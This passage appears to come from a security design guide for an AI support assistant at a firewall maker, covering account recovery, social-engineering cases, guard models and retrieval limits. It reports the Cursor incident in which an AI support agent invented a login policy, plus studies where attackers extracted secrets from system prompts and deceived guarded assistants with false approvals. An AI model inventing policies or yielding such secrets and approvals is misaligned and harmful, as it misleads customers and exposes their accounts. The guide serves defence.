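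The assistant should then tell the manager only what the code has returned, such as "pending until Thursday", and never announce on its own initiative that the change is done. An office that wrongly believes its recovery email has changed may close the old mailbox.

The same sequence would also work for adding an administrator or removing someone's second factor. For a remote unlock of the firewall, the vendor would skip steps 5 and 6, because there is no new address to confirm and a day's wait would defeat the purpose of unlocking it remotely.

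### A second AI model as the reviewer

Some vendors will prefer to have another AI model review each action, since it can apply a written policy without anyone coding every rule. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested this approach on simulated customer service.

PolicyGuard sits between the assistant and its tools. Actions that only read data run without review. When the assistant tries to change something, the reviewing model receives the proposed action, the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist that a model has drawn up from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the action or blocks it with a short message listing what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet confirmed the booking.

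Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on a public benchmark in which an AI plays the customer. In the airline part, the assistant should refuse 24 of the 50 tasks and make a change in the other 26 after following the right procedure. Each assistant tried every task four times, and its score is the share of tasks it got right all four times. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed code that can see the details of the proposed action but not the conversation.

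| Model running the assistant | No guard | ToolGuard (fixed code) | PolicyGuard (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three assistants handled the 24 refusal tasks correctly every time. ToolGuard made two of the three assistants worse overall because it blocked too many legitimate changes. With Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard reduced the number of change tasks done reliably from 13 of 26 to 5, while PolicyGuard raised it to 15.

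The gains are modest in absolute terms, since 12 points on 50 tasks is six tasks. Some of the differences for individual models could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement. Outside the airline tasks, reliable success rose by only about one point in both retail and telecom. In telecom, the assistant reliably handled only 9 of 88 refusal tasks with the guard, up from 8 without it.

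The independent reviewer seems to help beyond reminding the model of the rules. GPT 5.4 reached 58% with a separate reviewer and 50% when it checked its own proposed actions against the same policy and checklist. Using a smaller model as the reviewer gave 52% and cut the cost of a trial by about 13%.

ToolGuard's results are less damaging to the firewall maker's plan than they first seem, because the airline rules differ from the rules for request D. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier lookups, such as whether the assistant had offered insurance and whether the customer had agreed to the final summary. When they hid the conversation from one version of the reviewer, it failed on all 104 attempts at a legitimate change.

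They also prove why. Let *A* be the proposed action, *H* the history that led to it, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the chance that the action complies with policy. (This *p* is different from the share of attackers.) A guard that sees only *A* must give the same estimate for every history that ends in *A*, and its best estimate is the average of *p* over those histories. Its extra error, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, is E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)], or how much the right answer varies between histories that end in the same action. Suppose half of all identical booking attempts follow a customer's clear "yes" and the other half don't. The right answer is 1 or 0, the guard's best estimate is 0.5, and the extra error is 0.25. More computation doesn't reduce this error, because the guard can't see the history.

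PolicyGuard has the same limitation when the question is identity. An owner and a thief can have the same conversation with the assistant, so a reviewer that reads it can't distinguish them any better than a guard that sees only the action. The reviewer's instructions in the study partly reflect this, since they require it to trust values from tool results over values the user has claimed.

Kang and colleagues ran three small tests of deception on the refusal tasks. The guarded GPT 5.4 assistant reliably handled 21 of the 24 tasks when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, compared with all 24 when nobody tried to deceive it. It handled 23 when the customer falsely claimed to have passed an identity check, and 22 when the data it looked up contained a planted false approval. The unguarded assistant handled between 16 and 18, so the reviewer helped considerably.

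These scores are good for a system designed mainly for honest customers who get the procedure wrong, but not good enough for changes of account control, where attackers can try many times. If a reviewer wrongly approves one false claim in a hundred, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The tests also used three deceptions fixed in advance, whereas real attackers adjust theirs after each failure. Kang and colleagues call PolicyGuard a "probabilistic safeguard" and suggest combining it with fixed checks and human review where a deployment needs them.

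The firewall maker should therefore use fixed code for every condition it can check against a record, including who has signed in, what role they hold, whether the proof is recent and whether the waiting period is over. A second model can look for problems that only show up in the conversation. For example, the manager may have meant the address for invoices, not the recovery email, or the assistant may have proposed a change that nobody asked for. The second model should be able to stop the change, but its approval should never override a failed check. It is probably worth using only for actions that are hard to undo.

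The comparison does suggest that fixed code would work better if it explained its refusals. ToolGuard's standard error messages often led the assistant to retry without knowing what was wrong, while PolicyGuard's messages included the missing step. The firewall maker's code can return "this person needs to sign in again" instead of "request denied". The assistant can then give the manager a sign-in link, and the reason doesn't reveal anything about the account.

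Neither kind of guard helps an honest customer who can no longer open the mailbox on file. If Meta's comparison had worked, the tool would have refused these customers, who are among those who most need a recovery service. This gives vendors a strong incentive to accept a new address from the person asking. Doing so is safe only if the person can offer some other proof, which the vendor has to arrange before the customer is locked out.

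## Helping an administrator who is locked out

A locked-out administrator lacks the usual proof of identity, so the vendor has to accept some other evidence, and whatever it accepts becomes another way into the account. If a firewall maker requires a security key to sign in but replaces a lost key for anyone who can give the customer's office address, an attacker needs only the address.

Human help desks have made this decision for decades, and their failures show which checks staff skip and which prove little even when done.

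### What the Clorox help desk didn't ask

In July 2025 Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the IT services company it had hired to run its employee help desk, over a 2023 break-in. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint. From January 2023, Clorox's procedure required agents to send callers who had lost their passwords to MyID, a tool that verified them and let them reset the passwords themselves. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and their manager's name.

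On 11 August 2023 someone posing as an employee called the help desk several times. The complaint says the help desk reset the employee's passwords and MFA and changed the phone number that received their sign-in codes, all without verifying the caller. The agent should also have emailed the employee and their manager about the resets but allegedly didn't. The help desk then made the same mistake with the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security and had much wider access. Clorox says it detected the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing.

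Clorox is claiming $380 million. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* attributes $49 million of that to direct repair costs, and most of the rest is lost business. Clorox has also recovered $100 million from insurers. Cognizant responds that Clorox hired it only for narrow help-desk work, that it did this work reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported in March that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed.

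That ruling doesn't settle what happened on the calls. The complaint quotes only parts of them, and Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, said a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts. Reynolds also said that if the caller only had to ask, the failure was negligence, not social engineering.

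Following the procedure might not have been enough either. MyID could well have stopped the caller, but the fallback questions were weak because an outsider can often find out a username and a manager's name. The missing password-reset emails may have mattered more, since an employee who received one would know immediately whether they had asked for the reset.

The July 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA and their partners suggests that impostors prepare for such questions. It covers Scattered Spider, the criminal group that press reports link to the Clorox break-in. According to the advisory, members first find out what a help desk requires for a reset, then gather a particular employee's answers from social media, leaked databases and further calls. A vendor should therefore assume that attackers know its recovery procedure. The assistant can explain the procedure to everyone without weakening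 security, as long as the checks still work against someone who has read it.

The advisory recommends phishing-resistant MFA, training staff to recognise deceptive calls, and watching for suspicious logins. These measures protect the sign-in or help catch an intruder afterwards, but they don't cover how an agent should verify a caller who has lost their second factor. The advisory refers readers to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose *Incidents impacting retailers*, by Ellison and Whitehouse, urges organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for powerful accounts. The security firm MDSec more specifically advises calling the employee back on a number registered beforehand, never one the caller provides, and restricting who can perform resets.

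Impostors also pose as the help desk. In July 2020, callers claiming to be from Twitter's IT department got employees to enter their passwords on a fake sign-in page. The callers reached internal tools that could take over any user's account, hijacked more than 100 prominent ones and stole roughly $118,000 in bitcoin, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*. New York's financial regulator found that Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time. It also found that Twitter had added no significant protections after its staff began working from home, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. Twitter said it had since tightened its controls.

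The Twitter breach shows why account recovery needs two safeguards. A customer who receives a call about a recovery request needs a way to check that the call is from the vendor, such as by signing in or calling the published number. Resets by staff should also need a second employee's approval, because an internal tool that lets one employee take over any account is very valuable to a thief.

### One correct answer was enough

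Clorox is a single disputed case. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) measured how often phone carriers made a similar mistake. In a SIM swap, the carrier moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, and whoever holds that card receives the customer's calls and text messages. Customers whose card is faulty legitimately need this service.

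The researchers opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers and used them for at least a week. Research assistants then called customer service and followed a fixed script to request a SIM swap. They knew only the customer's name and phone number, which a stranger could easily learn, plus anything a stranger could get the carrier to record. All ten calls succeeded at each of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, PhoneArena reported. Nine of twenty succeeded at the two smaller carriers, Tracfone and US Mobile, for a total of 39 successes in 50 attempts.

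Callers had to pass only one challenge, however many they had already failed. Some challenges relied on account records that an outsider could influence without proving their identity. In the nine successful attempts at the smaller carriers, staff made the swap even though the caller never answered a challenge correctly. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' software did not require authentication before a swap. In a few calls, staff also revealed parts of the right answers as hints.

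The calls date from 2019, and T-Mobile told the researchers in 2020 that it had stopped using call logs for authentication. The researchers found tentative signs of stronger checks on ordinary contract accounts. Lee notes that the US telecoms regulator has cited the study in its rulemaking. Success rates could be much lower now, but any help desk could easily repeat the two design faults.

The first mistake is to ignore earlier failed checks once a person passes one. Suppose a vendor has three checks, which an attacker passes 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, while an honest person passes each one 90% of the time. These figures and the others in the worked examples below are invented, and the calculation assumes the checks are independent.

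| The person must pass | Attacker gets in | Honest person gets in |
|---|---|---|
| any one of the three | 64% | 99.9% |
| any two | 15% | 97.2% |
| all three | 1% | 72.9% |

If passing any one check is enough, adding a check makes the account less secure, because it gives an attacker another chance. Requiring two of the three checks shuts out far fewer honest people than requiring all three. It still leaves attackers with a 15% chance here, mainly because they have about an even chance of passing one of the checks, so the vendor should drop or replace that check.

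The second fault is leaving the check to the agent's memory. Staff at the two smaller carriers made the swap without a correct answer in 9 calls out of 20. If a second call has the same odds, an attacker who tries twice succeeds about 70% of the time. A vendor should therefore count failed attempts across calls and chats, and use the count to slow down recovery without locking out anyone who can still sign in.

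SIM swaps also make account recovery by text message less secure. Of 145 websites the researchers examined, 17 let someone who controlled only the phone number take over an account, because a text could both reset the password and serve as the second factor.

### What happens after someone loses a second factor

*We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) studied online services' recovery procedures, starting with the help pages of 1,303 websites, in English or German, that offered MFA. Most offered one way to recover, usually contacting support (38%) or entering a backup code (35%). About a quarter had no public information on recovering from a lost second factor.

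The researchers then created accounts on 71 of the sites, turned on MFA and went through recovery as if they had lost the second factor. They got back into 37 accounts, or 52%, and in most cases access to the email inbox was enough. Gerlitz and colleagues had also recovered about half of their test accounts.

Where an inbox was enough, an intruder who had taken over the mailbox could have turned off the MFA. The 34 failures were also a problem, because the researchers owned all 71 accounts and were wrongly refused. Test accounts may be harder to recover than real ones, since a new account has little history for support staff to check, but that doesn't explain why so many sites relied on the inbox.

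Amft and colleagues also found that help pages often didn't match what the sites did. This is a particular problem for a support assistant, which answers from those pages. If the firewall maker's manual still describes a recovery form that the company removed last year, the assistant will keep sending locked-out customers to it. Whenever the recovery procedure changes, someone at the company should go through all of it with a test account and correct the documentation before the assistant uses it.

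Older studies give a good reason not to fall back on security questions, since a colleague may guess the answers and the account's owner may forget them. In a 2009 study, acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users had forgotten their own answers within six months.

### A recovery procedure in order

NIST's digital identity guidelines recognise four kinds of recovery evidence:

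- a code the person saved earlier
- a code the service sends to an address or phone number already on file
- a code the service sends to a recovery contact, someone the person has named in advance, who passes it on
- a repeat of the identity proofing from enrolment

If an account allows sign-in at AAL2, the level the firewall maker uses for administrators, the service must require two codes that arrive by different methods, one code plus a remaining single factor such as the password, or repeated identity proofing.

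The firewall maker can't use the last option, because it never checked anyone's passport. A password plus an emailed code is also weaker than it seems if the same inbox can reset the password, because anyone who takes over that inbox can get both. The recovery process should ignore any password reset by email since the lockout began or in the few weeks before it.

With that exception, the firewall maker can build its procedure from six steps.

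1. The person enters a saved recovery code. The vendor hands these out when someone becomes an administrator, while they can still prove who they are, and accepts each one once. NIST requires enough randomness (64 bits) that guessing is hopeless. But people lose codes, or store them on the laptop that has just gone missing, so the vendor should ask administrators once a year whether they can still find theirs.

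2. A second administrator approves. They sign in with their own security key and confirm the request on the identity system's page. A colleague can walk down the corridor or recognise a voice, which gives the vendor evidence it can't get any other way. In one lab study of trusted contacts, 17 of 19 participants recovered their accounts, though some forgot whom they had chosen. The risk is that the colleague approves without checking, so the page should ask them to speak to the person first, on a number they already know. Many small offices have only one administrator. The vendor should press for a second when the account is new, and an outside IT contractor will do.

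3. The vendor sends a code to a contact already on file. Under NIST's rules the code expires within ten minutes if it goes by phone or text, and within a day if it goes by email. This is the comparison that the Instagram recovery tool failed to make. Contact details go out of date, and a thief may hold the mailbox, so it counts as one proof only. The vendor should also refuse to use an address that someone added in the last month, and use the previous one.

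4. The vendor notifies every registered contact that a recovery has begun, with instructions for anyone who didn't ask for it. NIST requires a notice of recovery, but a notice at the start lets the owner object before the thief gets in. Sending one each time a stranger types an account name into the public page would let pranksters flood the practice with warnings, which people then learn to ignore. It is better to send the notices once the person has passed one of the first three steps.

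5. If the person has only one proof, they wait, so that the real owner has time to object. The wait costs an honest person a day's work or more.

6. A trained employee handles the remaining cases, including any in which somebody objects.

Someone who passes two of the first three steps should get back in at once. NIST would require a second proof from someone who has only one, so a vendor that accepts a waiting period instead sets a lower standard than NIST does for federal agencies. That may be reasonable for the dental practice but probably isn't for a hospital.

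The quantities in the decision rule determine how long the wait should be. Suppose one in a hundred of the people who pass only the emailed code is an attacker, so *p* is 0.01. With *u*, the added chance of a successful attack, at 0.5 and the loss *L* at 5,000, letting them in immediately has an expected loss of 25 units per request. Suppose also that every owner would eventually object to an attacker's request, and that the share who have not yet objected halves every 12 hours. Each hour of waiting then removes about 5.6% of the remaining expected loss, which is 1.4 units in the first hour. If an honest administrator loses 0.5 units for each hour locked out, the wait is worth extending until the remaining expected loss is about 9 units, which takes roughly 18 hours.

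With two proofs, *p* might be 0.0001. The expected loss is then 0.25 units, and the first hour of waiting reduces that by only 0.014, so no wait is worthwhile. A vendor that makes everyone wait a day regardless of proof mostly penalizes people who saved their codes. The result depends on how quickly owners read their notices, so the waiting period should probably pause over weekends for businesses that are closed then.

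After any recovery, the vendor should end all sessions, issue new codes, and for a few days stop the recovered login from removing other administrators. That way, an impostor who gets through can't immediately lock out the people most likely to notice.

### Refusing recovery altogether

Some services will recover an account only with evidence that existed before the lockout. For example, according to the 2025 documentation of GitHub, the code-hosting site, support staff would not restore an account with two-factor authentication if the owner had lost both their second factor and their recovery methods. Someone who still knew their password could receive a code at their verified email address, then add proof from a device they had used before, an SSH key (a key file for connecting to servers) or an access token. GitHub could take up to three business days to review the request.

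This policy is easy to apply, and it leaves an impostor nobody to persuade. It suits software developers, who can reasonably store a code somewhere safe. But people who get locked out without having saved a code lose their accounts for good.

Attackers are overrepresented among people who ask for an exception, which weakens the case for granting one. Suppose 10,000 people request recovery and 100 are attackers. If 95% of honest people pass the earlier steps and 99% of attackers fail them, 495 honest people and 99 attackers are left asking for an exception, so one in six is an attacker. Suppose also that permanently losing the account does an honest customer 200 units of harm, and that letting an attacker in does 2,500. The decision rule then gives a threshold of 200/(200 + 2,500), or about 7%. One in six is above that threshold, so the vendor should refuse people at this stage unless it can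 find more evidence.

The odds that the person is honest are 5 to 1 and have to reach 12.5 to 1, so evidence that is 2.5 times as likely to come from an honest person as from an attacker would be just enough. A sympathetic story isn't enough, since attackers can tell one too. A code sent by post to the practice's registered address could be enough, as could a small payment from the bank account that paid the last invoice. Both checks are slow, and a former partner may have access to the address or the account. An emailed scan of a driving licence is weaker evidence, because scans are easy to forge and the vendor has nothing to compare it with.

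Unlike GitHub, the firewall maker can refuse to reopen the old account, open an empty one, and move the firewall's licence to it when someone proves that they have the device in front of them. The practice gets a working firewall but loses its old support cases. An impostor gets no records, saved settings or access to the practice's other equipment. This lowers *u* a great deal, so the vendor can accept weaker evidence. I expect it to settle most of the sad cases among small customers, but not those of a firm with equipment at forty sites.

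### When a person has to decide

Some cases need human judgement about the customer. The practice's only administrator may have died, or two partners may have fallen out and each claim the account. An objection to a recovery may come from the owner or from a thief with access to the owner's mailbox, and there is no fixed rule for telling which. The assistant should pass all such cases to an employee, and the account should stay unchanged during the investigation.

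But involving a human does not by itself make the process secure. Clorox alleges that its help desk reset credentials for an unverified caller on several calls in one day, and carrier staff helped callers guess. Those agents worked with customers who are nearly always honest, and their software would do what they asked. An employee in that position will eventually take a caller's word.

The support employee needs a written rule and a tool that enforces it. The firewall maker's recovery tool should stay locked until the identity system or the accounts department has recorded the required proofs and a second employee has approved the recovery. The first employee shouldn't be able to see the expected answers, so they can't give hints. A manager who wants to speed up a case should have to use the same tool. The rule should also set a deadline for replying, so that everyone who sends in documents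 gets an answer.

The assistant can write a summary for the employee, provided that the person's claims keep their "unverified" label.

### Request C at the dental practice

The office manager types request C on the public help page: "I have lost the administrator password; how do I get back in?" The assistant should first ask which password, because the firewall and the online account need different procedures.

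If the manager has lost the firewall's password but can still sign in to the online account, the assistant sends her there for the step-up check and the remote unlock. If she can't sign in, it explains the published reset at the device. Suppose the reset involves holding down a button on the firewall, which erases the password and the settings. The assistant can explain this to anyone who asks, while warning them to find the backup of the settings first and to leave the internet cable unplugged until they have set a new password.

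Holding the reset button proves only that someone is in the room, and that could be a cleaner or a visitor. In effect, the vendor relies on the practice to lock its door. The vendor can limit the damage by having the reset erase stored keys as well as settings, and by having the firewall alert the account's administrators when it next connects. The reset must not give control of the online account. Otherwise, anyone with five minutes alone with the firewall would also get the licences, the support cases and the recovery email.

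If the manager has lost access to the online account because her phone is broken, the assistant sends her to the recovery page. With the saved code from the office safe and another that the identity system emails to the address on file, she regains access within minutes. If the saved code is missing, the practice's IT contractor can approve the recovery instead. With only the emailed code, she waits about 18 hours, but she can still reset the firewall by hand in the meantime if patients' records are unreachable. If she can't get into the mailbox either, her case goes to an employee.

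| Step | What the assistant may do | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | explain what it looks like and link to the recovery page | identity system |
| Second administrator | explain how to ask a colleague, without naming one | the colleague, after signing in |
| Contact on file | start the request, without revealing the address | identity system |
| Notices | explain what they are for | fixed code sends them |
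| Waiting period | report the status that the code returns | fixed code, or an employee if someone objects |
| Remaining cases | open a case and record what the person says as unverified | two employees, under a written rule |

The assistant should never ask for a code in the chat. Its reply on the public page should be the same whether or not the account exists, for example "If we have an account under that name, its registered contacts will receive instructions." The manager may find this unhelpful, but the assistant can still tell her everything that doesn't depend on the account, including how long each route usually takes, so she can decide whether to search the safe, call the contractor or walk over to the firewall.

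## Choosing what the assistant can look up and say

Answer scoping means limiting which documents and data the assistant can draw on and what it may say. For example, an assistant can easily give the same reply whether or not an account exists if the model never receives the list of accounts. Otherwise, the vendor has to hope that the model doesn't reveal which accounts exist. The firewall maker can set limits at three points: when it fills the index (the store of passages the assistant searches), when a search runs for a particular person, and before a reply is sent.

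### What goes into the index

The index behind the public help page should contain only what the company has already published, such as manuals, support articles, release notes and security advisories. Duo's console assistant similarly draws its setup answers from documentation and Knowledge Base articles.

The assistant should not search past support tickets directly. They contain real questions with working answers, but also customers' names, firewall versions and sometimes a pasted password. If a ticket contains a useful fix, an employee can rewrite it as a public article, which also helps customers who never open the chat. The assistant should not have access to internal bug reports or engineers' notes at all.

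Some documents are neither public nor private, such as an installation guide for contractors. Each needs a label that sets which access tier may read it, and the labels are a weak point. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed code placed between a model and 105 invented clinic documents. With labels written by hand, the code made the right decision for all 2,520 pairs of reader and document. Language models that wrote the labels instead rated sensitivity correctly for 78% to 86% of documents, but the worst model reproduced the list of roles allowed to read a document only 23% of the time. When each model labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model.

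The 23% partly measures disagreement with the researchers' own labels, but the changes between runs don't depend on whose labels are right. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a model can describe what a document contains but can't decide who should receive it, and that someone accountable should make that choice. A firewall maker has few kinds of document, so an employee can label them one folder at a time.

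People also forget to label documents. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) describes a prototype in which sales agents received HR policy in most queries because one field was omitted, even though every permission check passed. The code should therefore treat an unlabelled document as restricted to staff.

### Filtering before the model receives the text

Suppose an anonymous visitor searches for "reset", and six of the eight closest passages come from a staff-only repair guide. The easiest filter to build drops those six after the search has returned all eight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this "insufficient alone" for regulated data, because the store has already returned the restricted text and only the filter keeps it from the model. The answer also draws on only two passages, when the manual may have contained eight good ones.

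It is safer to store the permitted tiers with each passage and have the database apply them during the search, so that the repair guide is never a candidate. However, a change of policy then means updating every affected passage. For the most sensitive material, the vendor can keep a separate store for each group of readers, though this involves some duplication. The firewall maker should probably filter by tier inside the search, keep the later filter as a backup, and keep each customer's saved settings in a separate store. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains the reason for separate stores. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, warns that attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents in a shared system even when its authentication works.

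*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of document-searching assistants. In one experiment, by Namboothiri, searching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of the basic queries. The survey groups this experiment with studies that score retrieval and access, not the wording of replies, so 86.1% is not the share of users who saw a secret. Another study in the survey moved the check into the database engine, and leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The two starting rates differ widely, so the size of the benefit depends on the system. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises Namboothiri's broader argument that the permission check must come before any component that has learned its behaviour from data.

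Early filtering can also leave a person without an answer. When the *Context Kubernetes* prototype limited each search properly, queries sent to the wrong department's documents returned nothing useful, a problem the leaks had hidden. When this happens, an assistant should tell the person that it has no page on the subject and offer another way to get help.

If the assistant cannot evaluate permissions for a query, its search should return no documents. Amazon Quick, AWS's workplace assistant, works this way, according to *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, but only for document collections that a customer created with permission support. The customer can't change that setting later, so a builder should settle the tiers before loading any documents.

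### Why the model can't be trusted with a secret

Recent tests suggest that instructions about what not to reveal would fail if a vendor gave the model everything instead of limiting what it can look up.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random code in the instructions of 363 models and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, got the code out of 296 of them. The researchers had not finished testing 50 of the others and had discarded 17, so the study doesn't show that any model is safe. Because it counted a single success as a leak, it is a poor guide to how often a model would leak the code, but one leak is enough to expose a password or an unannounced flaw.

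Live products did no better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and more than 80% on each platform leaked their instructions. About half of the applications that leaked had been told not to. Builders therefore can't rely on such orders, though they may still help, since the applications that didn't leak may have contained them more often. In 1.6% of the leaks, or roughly 17 applications, the instructions included access secrets such as the keys that programs use to sign in to other services.

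Buying a better model may not prevent leaks. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that more capable models leaked more. Eight leading models refused every direct request for a secret number, but the researchers could recover a four-digit number from one model's ordinary replies 82% of the time.

Models also have trouble deciding whom to answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models could apply access rules to database questions, and found that the models that leaked less tended to refuse people who were entitled to an answer. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) found that customer-service agents had almost no awareness of confidentiality, and that instructions improved this but often made the agents worse at their ordinary work. Both papers tested models well behind current ones, but the trade-off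 they found mostly disappears when the restricted data isn't in the input, because a model that has only public pages can answer freely and, as Thornton and colleagues put it, "cannot disclose a record it was never given".

The assistant's instructions should therefore contain nothing confidential. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat them as a secret or a security control. A builder can check a draft by asking whether the company would mind seeing it on its help page. The visitor's sign-in status can be included because the visitor already knows it. The key for the licence database should be left out, as should an order such as "never mention the weak reset code on older models", which would reveal the weakness to anyone who extracted it.

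### Checking the reply on its way out

The last limit applies to the finished reply. Fixed code is good at catching things with a predictable form, such as a link to another company's website, an email address, or a string that looks like a key, but poor at catching facts, because a model can word the same fact in many ways.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated long copied passages, but someone who could ask three questions and adjust them after each reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Lists of forbidden words have similar weaknesses. Amazon Quick's list holds up to 50 entries and looks for exact matches, so a paraphrase gets through, and AWS warns that such controls don't replace configuring access. The firewall maker should use the reply check to catch accidental disclosures and rely on the earlier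 limits on what the assistant can look up to protect secrets.

### Wording the answers

For every class of request, the assistant should answer from published documentation and link to the page. It should put the protective step first, because people in a hurry stop reading once they think they have what they need. If it can't do what the person asks, it should tell them where they can do it. Duo's assistant does a simple version of this, telling administrators when it doesn't have the ability they asked for.

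For guidance that strengthens protection, the assistant should just answer. Questions about why the person wants to know would only lose a manager who asked request A between two patients. The firewall maker's reply could be:

> Ask every administrator to register a security key or passkey first, so nobody gets locked out. Then open Settings, choose Administrators, and switch on "Require a second factor". The full steps are in the administrator guide under "Turning on MFA".

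Published facts need a date or version number as well, since a correct answer from last year may be wrong now. In the reply to request B, the invitation to sign in comes last:

> I recommend installing version 7.5, which fixes the flaw announced this week. The flaw affects versions 7.0 to 7.4, and your version number is at the bottom of the Status page. If you can't update today, I suggest turning off remote management until you can. The advisory has the details. I can't look up your firewall on this page, but if you administer it, you can sign in to the portal and I can check it there.

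Guidance that restores access should start with whatever could make the situation worse. Once the manager has explained that request C is about the firewall's password, the assistant can offer the routes already described for someone who is locked out:

> Don't press the reset button yet, because it erases your settings. If you can still sign in to your online account, you can unlock the firewall from there and keep your settings. If you can't, find your settings backup, unplug the internet cable and hold the reset button for ten seconds. Leave the cable out until you have set a new password. I can't reset passwords or look up accounts in this chat.

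That last sentence is better than "I can't help with that for security reasons", which gives the manager no next step. The assistant also shouldn't ask her to prove who she is, because it would be both setting the questions and judging her answers.

When a visitor asks about a specific account, a clarifying question can accidentally break the rule against confirming accounts or naming administrators. If a visitor asks who runs the firewall at Smith Dental and the assistant replies, "Do you mean the Leeds practice or the York one?", the visitor learns that both are customers. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before the system looks for matches, so that an anonymous visitor's question matches no accounts. When the assistant declines to look up an account, it should phrase the refusal as a general limit, because "I can't show you Smith Dental's record"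 confirms that the record exists.

Requests to change who controls an account need the shortest replies. For request D, the public assistant can explain that the user will find the setting under Account, then Security, after signing in, and that the assistant can't change the address from this page.

### Newly announced flaws

Vendors and researchers usually handle flaws by coordinated disclosure, the practice of fixing a flaw before publishing its details. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and prepares an update, and the two agree on a date to publish. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. Yang and colleagues similarly reported the leaks they found to the vendors and replaced the platforms' names with letters in their results. Two of the vendors, Alibaba and Baidu, rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

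Attackers may need only hours to exploit a published flaw, so the assistant should give everyone the advisory, the affected versions and the fix as soon as the advisory is published. The team that publishes advisories should add each one to the assistant's index at the same time. If the index isn't updated until the next morning, the assistant will tell customers overnight that an outdated version is the latest. Advisories also change as engineers find more affected product models, so ordinary code should compare the version number with the current advisory's list, and the language model should only put the result into a sentence.

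The assistant should add nothing from internal reports, such as how engineers reproduced the flaw or which customers it has affected. The vendor can prevent this by keeping those reports out of the index. The vendor should also turn off web search for these questions, or the assistant may fetch a stranger's account of how to exploit the flaw and present it under the vendor's name.

Someone may also ask about a flaw that the vendor is still fixing. The assistant should reply that it has found no published advisory and explain how to report a suspected flaw. It shouldn't claim that the product has no such flaw, because it doesn't know that. Because the index contains only published pages, the reply is the same whether or not engineers are working on a fix, so nobody can use the assistant to learn whether one is under way.

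This leaves customers exposed for a while to a flaw the vendor knows about. If attackers are already using it, the vendor should probably publish a warning and a workaround before the update is ready. The vendor's security staff have to make that decision, and the assistant should then repeat what they publish.

### Invented answers as a security fault

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that the product logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a reply signed "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no new policy, and Sam was an AI system. eWeek, relying on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, reports that the email described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature". Users announced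 they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised for the incorrect reply and said the company was investigating a bug.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records the case mainly as an invented policy that led to lost subscriptions, but the policy was also wrong security advice. An unexpected logout can mean that an intruder has ended the owner's sessions. These customers had only hit a bug, but a customer whose account had been broken into could have received the same reassurance and done nothing.

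The firewall maker could do more damage with a more ordinary mistake, wrongly telling customers that their version is safe. If 400 customers make request B in the week of the announcement and the assistant makes this mistake with 5% of them, 20 offices will stop looking for the update.

OWASP includes misinformation in its list of security risks for AI applications. Invicti, a web-security company, notes that misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 edition, and that it ranked far higher by recorded incidents than in the community vote. Security practitioners may therefore underrate it.

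The best defence is to let the assistant state a policy, a version number or a security setting only with a link to the page that contains it. Ordinary code can check that the page exists and that the version number or setting appears on it. This rule would probably have caught Sam's reply, because the policy it described didn't exist and so had no page to link to. It won't catch a reply that misrepresents a real page. The assistant should also identify itself as AI. Critics faulted Cursor because its assistant didn't.

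When the assistant gives a wrong security answer, the vendor should treat it like a flaw in the product. It should put someone in charge of the problem, use the chat logs to find everyone who received the answer, and send them the correction. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because customers who believed the answer have no reason to complain.

### Never asking for a password or a code

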